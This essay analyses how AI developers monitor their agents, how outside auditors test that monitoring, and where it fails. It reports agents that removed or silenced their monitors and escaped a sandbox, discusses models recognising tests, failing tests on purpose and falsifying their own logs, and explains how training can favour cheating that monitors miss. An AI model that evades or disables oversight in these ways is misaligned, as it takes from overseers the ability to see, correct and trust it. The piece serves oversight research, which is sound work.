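GovAI asks companies to publish the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. The delay matters because an agent may finish an attack in an hour, and a review two days later can only limit further damage. GovAI also asks companies to make synthetic attacks resemble real ones. This is the hardest request to meet because nobody has a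 large collection of real attacks by capable, misaligned models to compare the synthetic ones with.

### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a monitor catches all 300 synthetic attacks in a test. If its true miss rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A monitor that misses 1% of attacks of a given kind has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of catching all 300 in a test. A perfect score therefore puts the 95% upper bound on the miss rate for such attacks at about 1%. With no misses in n tests, the bound is roughly 3 ÷ n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a miss. A single miss in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6%.

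The tests may be less independent than they look. If testers made the 300 transcripts by writing ten versions of each of 30 attacks, and the monitor treats all versions of an attack alike, they have in effect run only 30 tests, and the bound rises to about 9.5%. Developers can also make a test less informative by fixing the monitor after each miss and rerunning the same transcripts. The monitor will eventually catch all 300, even if it has improved on nothing else, so developers need new transcripts for the final measurement.

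Even a large, fresh test set can bound a monitor's miss rate only for behaviour similar to what the set contains. Suppose all 300 transcripts in a test set show agents stealing passwords, but one in ten real attacks would be subtle sabotage of research, which the monitor always misses. The monitor would then miss at least 10% of real attacks, and testing it on another 3,000 transcripts of password theft would not reveal this.

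### Testing the whole system

Tests that use synthetic transcripts also do not check whether the monitor is running or whether anyone receives its alerts. In the cases OpenAI reported in October, agents removed one monitor and silenced another. To find such weaknesses in advance, testers have to study the code and settings around the monitor. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, METR (2026) warned that further training might only make models better at evading monitoring. It said that evaluators could not rule this out with ordinary pre-release tests because they would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

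METR had already tried such an exercise at Anthropic, where a METR staff member, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking part of the company's monitoring and security systems (*Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, METR 2026). Anthropic gave him substantial access and made employees available to answer questions. He found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. METR judged that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. Anthropic received his 26-page report, and some METR staff saw a redacted version.

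Rein expected Anthropic's monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a highly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but he thought it much less likely to catch any given attack. For example, a monitor that independently has a 30% chance of catching each attack has about a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten (1 − 0.7¹⁰). That is reassuring if the company stops the model at the first alarm and the earlier attacks did little harm, but much less so if one of them weakened the monitoring.

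He also tested whether the models could recognise a good plan for getting past the controls. He gave them 32 ideas, half of which a person had judged good and half bad. The best model classified 59% correctly, against 50% for guessing. A monitoring researcher classified about 90% of a random sample of 12 correctly. Rein wrote that much of his confidence in the monitoring depended on the models not knowing how it worked. He expected that misaligned models trained on all the relevant code could get away with serious attacks. His favourable conclusions therefore apply to the models Anthropic had in early March, and a more knowledgeable model could invalidate them even if the monitor stayed the same.

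### The pilot at OpenAI

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a similar exercise at OpenAI, which ran from July 21 to August 11, 2026, with one person from METR and one from Redwood Research. They mainly tried to estimate what fraction of agents' work OpenAI monitored, and whether agents could in principle disable or subvert the monitoring. They could read OpenAI's internal code, its documentation, and the monitors' prompts and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found a number of previously unknown gaps in the monitoring.

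OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a short summary on October 22. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the conditions of the review. The two evaluators worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. Their organisations agreed to publish only a broad summary and let OpenAI redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the organisations could not disclose those redactions on their own, though they said they expected more transparency in future.

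The last condition matters more than the redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing else important to its conclusions. The Hugging Face investigators made a similar statement. Readers of the October summary have no such assurance, so if a topic is missing, they cannot tell whether the reviewers had nothing to report or OpenAI removed it.

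OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. Checking the patches should be much easier than finding the vulnerabilities was, since the reviewers could repeat each attack on the repaired system. The reviewers also assessed the monitoring only as it stood on or before July 21, three months before the summary appeared, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked.

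Two reviewers who search a monitoring system for gaps separately can roughly estimate how many remain from how much their lists overlap. Suppose one finds 12 gaps, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 6 of the second's 10, or 60%. If the first reviewer also found 60% of all the gaps, there are about 20 (12 ÷ 0.6). Together the two have found 16, so about 4 remain. The estimate will usually be too low, because both reviewers are likely to find the easiest gaps, which increases the overlap.

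Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) reports a pilot test of an Anthropic monitor that allows or blocks an agent's next action.

### Who controls the auditors

A developer can still influence a monitoring channel that its AI system cannot. Even if it gives outside auditors accurate records, it can influence what the public learns by choosing which records the auditors see, which employees they meet, what they may publish and whether they can come back. Critics of the Hugging Face investigation raised this objection when they disputed its independence.

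In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. Later that month, leaders of the main American AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes independent external auditors. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) points out that these promises left open who would pay the evaluators, how much access they would have and whom they would report to.

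Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not meet that standard. Readers of a favourable report will not know how much the partnership affected it, though the partnership does not show that Accenture's findings will be biased. Anthropic accepts that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work.

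Anthropic has also given six METR researchers employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomes the access but argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. He says the evaluators will have as many documents to read as an employee does and will spend most of their time keeping up with them. METR does at least depend less on AI companies' money than a paid contractor would. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But Anthropic could review and edit the published summary of that test, subject to METR's approval of the final text.

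### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four outside organisations. The table draws on the terms that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
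| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR proposed; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

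According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that the industry has no standards yet for such work.

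Another objection, from thezvi, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This omission is serious for monitoring because OpenAI's responders had received warnings before the Hugging Face attack and let the tests continue. An assessor who examined only the monitor would have missed that failure.

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can still withhold evidence, but Apollo can tell readers when it does, which is an improvement on the summer pilot. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. It can also explain how any redactions affect them.

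This protection still depends on employees being willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who fear for their jobs may tell an assessor less, and the assessor will have no way to know what they left out.

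Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access. They worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, and an evaluator with access to several companies would be an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents this year, including the theft of a key for using public AI models, though it believes nobody reached sensitive information.

A dispute over secrecy followed METR's November review of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as accepting that heavy redaction made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers speed up too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had redacted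 some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. McCandlish's argument is a reasonable one for withholding the causes of the speed-up, and it would also justify withholding details of how to evade a monitor. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a monitor's catch rate or the share of work a company monitors, which are the figures GovAI wants published.

So far, the evaluators have depended on companies to invite them. A court, however, can compel a company to hand over records. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the case goes ahead, it could reveal evidence that OpenAI did not choose to share, but years too late to be useful for monitoring.

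### How long a result stays valid

Even a thorough and fully independent audit covers only one monitoring system and the models it monitored at the time. "Loss of Oversight", a report from the UK AI Security Institute, considers how later models could undermine current methods. Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities. They combined the experts' views with published research and their own analysis, and identified more than 20 ways in which oversight could degrade.

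| Source of evidence | Verdict in May 2026 | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Most informative, but under significant pressure | Models that reason in internal states people cannot read |
| Actions | A minimum level of oversight, insufficient alone | Harmful actions that do not look incriminating |
| Evaluations | Validity of some alignment audits already under threat | Models that recognise tests and change their behaviour |
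| Memory and learning | Helpful to overseers while memories are in text | Memories stored as numbers, or models that keep learning during use |
| Internal activations | A promising backstop, mostly immature | Internal representations that people cannot interpret |
| Training models to be honest | Early, but possibly a central method later | Honesty that does not carry over from training to real use |

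The report rates each threat for likelihood and severity. It calls a threat "likely" if it has an estimated 55% to 75% chance of reaching the stated severity before AI systems fully automate AI research. The highest severity rating is for threats that would substantially compromise a channel and leave overseers with no clear fallback. The ratings do not cover systems far more capable than people.

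If models wrote less of their reasoning and also became better at recognising tests, overseers would have to rely more on actions and activations. The UK AI Security Institute adds that developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so some of them could weaken unnoticed. The fall in GPT-6 Astra's chain-of-thought monitorability, for example, became public in September only because OpenAI had measured it. A monitor validated on GPT-5.6 Sol's transcripts would have needed retesting on Astra's, even if the monitor's code had not changed.

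The experts disagreed about several questions that affect how much such losses would matter:

- Will models that reason in hidden internal states replace those that reason in text? If they do, overseers will lose one of their best sources of evidence.
- Can developers prevent harm by watching actions and blocking or reversing suspicious ones? If so, they can tolerate weaker evidence about whether a model is aligned.
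- Do honeypots, which are staged scenarios meant to bring out misbehaviour, reveal what a model would do in real use? The answer affects how much weight a developer should give them when it decides whether to release a model.
- Will a model trained to be honest with its overseers stay honest outside training, or will it only learn to appear honest there?

Astra's results are relevant to the first question but do not settle it, because a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down even if it does not have the kind of architecture the experts were asked about.

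Interviews are a good way to learn which problems knowledgeable people take seriously and why they disagree, especially when much of the evidence is inside companies. They cannot measure how often a monitor misses an attack. The institute chose the 25 people rather than sampling them at random, so their answers cannot be used to calculate what share of experts hold a view. Experts who have read the same papers and used the same models may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 25 independent observations would be. Some may know of results their employers do not let them discuss.

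The likelihood ratings are the authors' judgements, informed by the interviews, and later events can test them only slowly. If the authors had rated 20 problems "likely" and their judgement was sound, 11 to 15 of them should eventually occur. But a single change, such as a move to hidden reasoning, could cause several of them at once, so even a count that matched the forecast might reflect one correct guess.

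## Where the comparison with adversarial sensing fails

Few authors directly compare overseeing AI with defending sensors, and work that joins the two subjects often treats the AI system as the victim. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), for example, surveys attacks that mislead an agent by falsifying its sensors, and suggests that agents confirm each reading with other sensors or a challenge before trusting it.

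In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) use a method from safety engineering that describes a system as a loop. A controller sends commands through an actuator to a process, and a sensor reports the state of the process back to the controller. In a heated room, the thermostat is the controller, the boiler's switch is the actuator, the room is the process and a thermometer is the sensor. When people oversee an AI system, they are the controller and the AI is part of the process. A room cannot adjust its thermometer, but Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI could manipulate what the sensor channel reports and might have its own model of the people in control. They leave open whether their method would work for AI at or above human level.

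### Laws of nature and models of behaviour

Sensor defence usually starts from known equations. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), on flight control under sensor attacks, uses a standard form:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

Here x(t) is the aircraft's state at step t, u(t) is the command it receives, and A and B are tables of numbers that describe how it moves. Suppose at most two of five sensors are under attack. A computer can try all ten ways of choosing three sensors to trust, and keep every starting state that fits the equations and those three sensors' readings. It always keeps the true starting state, because at least one choice contains only unattacked sensors. The equations rule out many false states.

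No equation of this kind links an AI system's outputs to its aims. A system whose aim is to help and one whose aim is to appear helpful can produce the same helpful reply, so no number of such replies can rule out either aim. Overseers can build a statistical model of how an agent usually behaves, but further training can change that behaviour, whereas the mechanics governing a centrifuge are fixed.

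The comparison works better for an agent's effects on the world. Bruce describes how Libya tried to make it look as if a fire had disabled its chemical weapons plant at Rabta. It painted burn marks on the walls, burned tyres to make smoke, and sent ambulances to the scene. American intelligence first reported the fire as real. In March 1990, an analyst who had just taken a course on deception compared the competing explanations and found that the fire was staged and the plant still worked. Paint and tyres could not reproduce everything that a real fire would have done to the building. Similarly, an agent that falsely claims to have paid a bill cannot easily make the money appear in the supplier's account.

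But if Libya had only announced that it intended to close the plant, no photograph could have shown whether the announcement was sincere. Overseers often need to know similar things about an AI system, such as whether it tried its best on a test.

### One cause for many false readings

The rule that accurate sensors must outnumber corrupted ones is useful only if something limits how many an attacker can corrupt. In a power grid, an attacker must do more work to corrupt each additional meter. But an AI system that writes its own log, reasoning and final report can falsify all three for the same reason and with little extra work.

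Suppose overseers take a majority vote among five channels, each of which is wrong 10% of the time. If the channels fail independently, three or more will be wrong at once only about 0.9% of the time. But if all five are wrong whenever the system has something to hide, and this happens 10% of the time, the vote will also be wrong 10% of the time, making it no more accurate than a single channel.

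Limits on access can restore the bound. If the agent cannot change the bank's records, at least one channel stays accurate, however strong the agent's reason to falsify it. This holds only while the agent cannot acquire someone else's access. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), which applies a standard list of computer security threats to oversight, warns that an agent with an overseer's credentials could act as that overseer and bypass oversight completely.

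### Training on the alarms

An enemy rarely gets to practise against the defender's alarms, although espionage can give it nearly the same advantage. In the early 1980s, American officials studied what Soviet spies had revealed about US satellites. According to Bruce, the officials concluded that espionage and press leaks had already taught the Soviet Union how the usual methods of intelligence collection worked. A committee set up in 1984 therefore promoted new methods that very few people knew about.

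In adversarial sensing, people have to work out countermeasures from documents that spies occasionally supply, whereas training can produce countermeasures that nobody devised. Suppose a model can cheat in two ways, and a monitor catches 99% of attempts at the first and 20% of attempts at the second. Undetected cheating earns a reward of 1, the same as honest success, and detected cheating earns nothing. Over thousands of attempts, the first way earns 0.01 on average and the second earns 0.8, so training strengthens the second even if the model has no information about the monitor. Honest work would earn more only if it succeeded more than 80% of the time, so the risk is greatest on tasks where honest work usually fails.

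Unlike a plant operator, an AI developer can decide how much of this practice to allow. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), Anthropic says it does not train its models against the monitor it uses to find reward hacking, though repairing training tasks after an alarm can still let some influence through.

### Who writes the report and who reads it

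At Natanz, the inspectors counted the centrifuges themselves. Overseers of AI often rely on an account that the monitored system wrote, and they usually need another AI system to read it. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Axios, 2026) cites a researcher's comment, in an analysis of the Hugging Face attack, that agents produce too much activity for people to realistically monitor without more AI.

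A monitor built on a similar model may share the monitored system's blind spots. A weaker model may fail to understand what it reads, and Diario TI reports that Anthropic's monitors are weaker than the models they watch. A language model can also be misled by the text it is checking, unlike the formula a power grid uses to find bad readings. In METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring in March, even very basic attempts at manipulation fooled the monitors.

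These differences all put the AI overseer in a worse position than the plant engineer, but the overseer also has some advantages that few defenders of sensors have had.

### Copying, pausing and rerunning

A developer can restart many copies of an agent from the same point, and OpenAI plans to do this to explain the October cases. Overseers can also question copies that have no memory of one another's answers, which no intelligence service can do with a defector. But agreement among the copies is weak evidence that they are honest, because they had the same training and may all give the same false answer.

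Developers can also stop the system while they decide what to do. While access to its long-running model was paused, OpenAI used the model's failures to build new evaluations. In August, OpenAI said a significant number of tasks involving Astra and models built for cybersecurity work remained paused until they met stricter security requirements.

Recorded activity lets developers test a new monitor on an old failure. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through its expanded system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. A live case in September is better evidence because it did not depend on hindsight. A model in training reached the internet, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing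 the alert three minutes later.

Developers also have an advantage in setting permissions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends treating a model much like an untrusted insider, and notes that developers can restrict an AI system more finely than an employee because its tasks are likely to be more specialised. An agent that pays invoices could have access to one account for one hour, with a limit of £500 per payment, while most people could not do their jobs under such restrictions.

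All these advantages belong to whoever runs the system, so an outside auditor has them only if the developer shares them. They also weaken if a copy recognises a rerun as a test, or if the agent acts faster than anyone can pause it. Barrett and colleagues list this speed difference as one way people could lose control.

### Whether "adversary" is the right word

The agents that weakened their own monitoring in October 2026 may have read their instructions too literally. Barrett and colleagues stress that an AI system can work exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. In one of their scenarios, an AI refuses a command because it understands better than the person who gave it that obeying would be dangerous. In another, an AI ignores some commands because its designers built it to pursue only some of their goals. Neither system is hostile, but people have less control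 over both than they believe.

The mathematics of sensor defence does not require hostility either. *Secure Safety Filter* counts a sensor as under attack if its reading contains an added error at any time, and puts no restriction on what the error is, so a loose wire could meet the definition. Protecting a monitoring channel is also useful whether or not an agent is hostile. If no agent can edit the list of people who receive alerts, those people will get the alerts whether an agent wanted to hide something or misread its instructions. Restricting an agent's access therefore does not imply that it is suspected of wrongdoing.

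A monitor's miss rate on ordinary mistakes is a fair guide to how often it will miss a careless agent's mistakes, but not to how often it will miss the actions of an agent that looks for gaps in the monitoring. Overseers who cannot tell which kind of agent they have should assume it looks for gaps when an undetected action could do serious harm. But if they treat every anomaly as deception, they risk repeating the CIA's false alarms under James Angleton.

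### A channel beyond the system's influence

The strictest position is that the monitored system must not be able to influence at least one channel at all. Few authors defend it in those words, though Akidau comes close in calling out-of-band records the only reliable foundation for accountability. *Artificial Id* (2026) makes a related argument about agents that adapt to the consequences of their actions. Someone who falsified the apparent consequences could change such an agent's later behavior without touching its model or giving it a command. The paper therefore treats the integrity of the channels that report consequences as a security issue, and calls for authentication, isolation and a record of where each observation came from. But its attacker is an outside party, and the paper leaves open whether existing analyses of reward tampering apply to its kind of agent.

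The best argument for independent channels comes from the mirror-world proof, which shows that consistently corrupted readings can look the same as sound ones. Overseers therefore need some evidence that the system did not shape. The strongest objection is that the channels hardest to influence reveal the least. For example, an electricity meter cannot show whether a model sabotaged an experiment. Perhaps every useful channel is open to some influence from the system.

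A defender can reply that a protected channel does not have to cover everything overseers want to know, because they can use it to check more informative channels, as when they compare an agent's log with the records of a mail gateway. An experiment could test this position by having two teams look for staged tampering. Both teams would have the same logs and agent reasoning, but only one would also have the protected record. If both caught the same share of cases, including cases staged by people trying hard to corrupt the other channels, the protected record would not be necessary for detecting that kind of tampering.

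### Alignment first

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, calls alignment "the primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour. Monitoring supports it by showing developers what to improve and by acting as "an additional layer of protection" against misbehaviour that it detects. This view is attractive partly because monitoring often finds harm only after it has begun, while a model with good aims would not attempt it. Even so, OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power.

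The strongest objection is that the evidence for alignment comes largely through channels that the model can influence. Astra often recognises tests and can control much of its written reasoning, so Transformer raises the concern that the model may only be pretending to behave well. If so, the main safeguard and the evidence that it works could fail at the same time.

OpenAI replies that the worrying results come largely from adversarial tests. It also says it found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That finding answers only part of the objection, since deliberately failing a test can need very little reasoning. OpenAI accepts that developers need ways to audit alignment that do not depend on the chain of thought.

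Two findings would count against this position. Records that a model cannot influence might show far more misconduct in ordinary use than its alignment tests had predicted, or misconduct might rise greatly when researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, provided that the suppression had not disturbed something else. Pachocki said OpenAI would withhold further scaling if monitorability fell below a certain level. If the company published that level, outsiders could tell when its own evidence counted against this position.

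### Many partial channels

The third position is that every channel has weaknesses, so monitoring should combine channels whose weaknesses differ. Engineers call this defence in depth. OpenAI's expanded monitoring, announced on October 29, follows this approach. Probes screen a model's activations, a second model reviews its reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent reconstructs suspicious cases. Diario TI reports that, for sensitive work, the company also compares these findings with network records.

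Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this approach depends on independence. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but a risk of 10% if they always fail together.

The strongest objection is that real safeguards share too many weaknesses. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail, such as early deception by the model or a sudden jump in its abilities. Learning from human feedback and two other techniques that fit easily into current training methods shared almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai relied on their own judgement and did not include monitoring, so their comparison does not show how often monitoring channels fail together.

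However, some techniques in the same comparison complemented each other. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which reads and alters a model's internal activations, together covered six of the seven conditions, though it is uncertain whether debate fits into current training. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest.

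Developers can also measure what one layer misses. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity its probes have cleared to the next layer. If that layer found four real problems in the sample, the probes would probably have missed about 80 in all (4 ÷ 0.05). This estimate excludes problems that the next layer also misses.

Layers of monitoring protect only the work that passes through them. Diario TI reports that about 10% of the internal coding traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, although in March the company had said it covered 99.9%. The strongest evidence against this position would be a large set of staged attacks in which channels of different kinds kept missing the same cases. Adding channels would then take money and attention without reducing the risk much.

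### Where the positions part

The three positions are partly compatible, and OpenAI's practice includes elements of each, but they lead to different decisions when an informative channel weakens. Suppose a new model writes down half as much of its reasoning as the last one, passes every alignment test and sets off no alarms. Someone who requires a protected channel would limit the model to work that people can check against outside records. Someone who puts alignment first could release it more widely if the tests were convincing enough. Someone who relies on many channels would add probes and outcome checks, then test whether they miss the same attacks.

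A record with no incidents would not settle the disagreement, since a model may have done no harm simply because it was not capable enough. According to Diario TI, METR concluded in its October review of Anthropic's risk report that the risk was low mainly because of the models' limited abilities, not because of the safeguards.

The positions differ most on work that leaves no outside record of whether the system did it honestly, such as safety research that a model could deliberately make mediocre. The first position implies that overseers should not depend on such work until people can check it independently. The second depends on the model's alignment, and the third on signs in its reasoning and activations, both of which may disappear at the same time.
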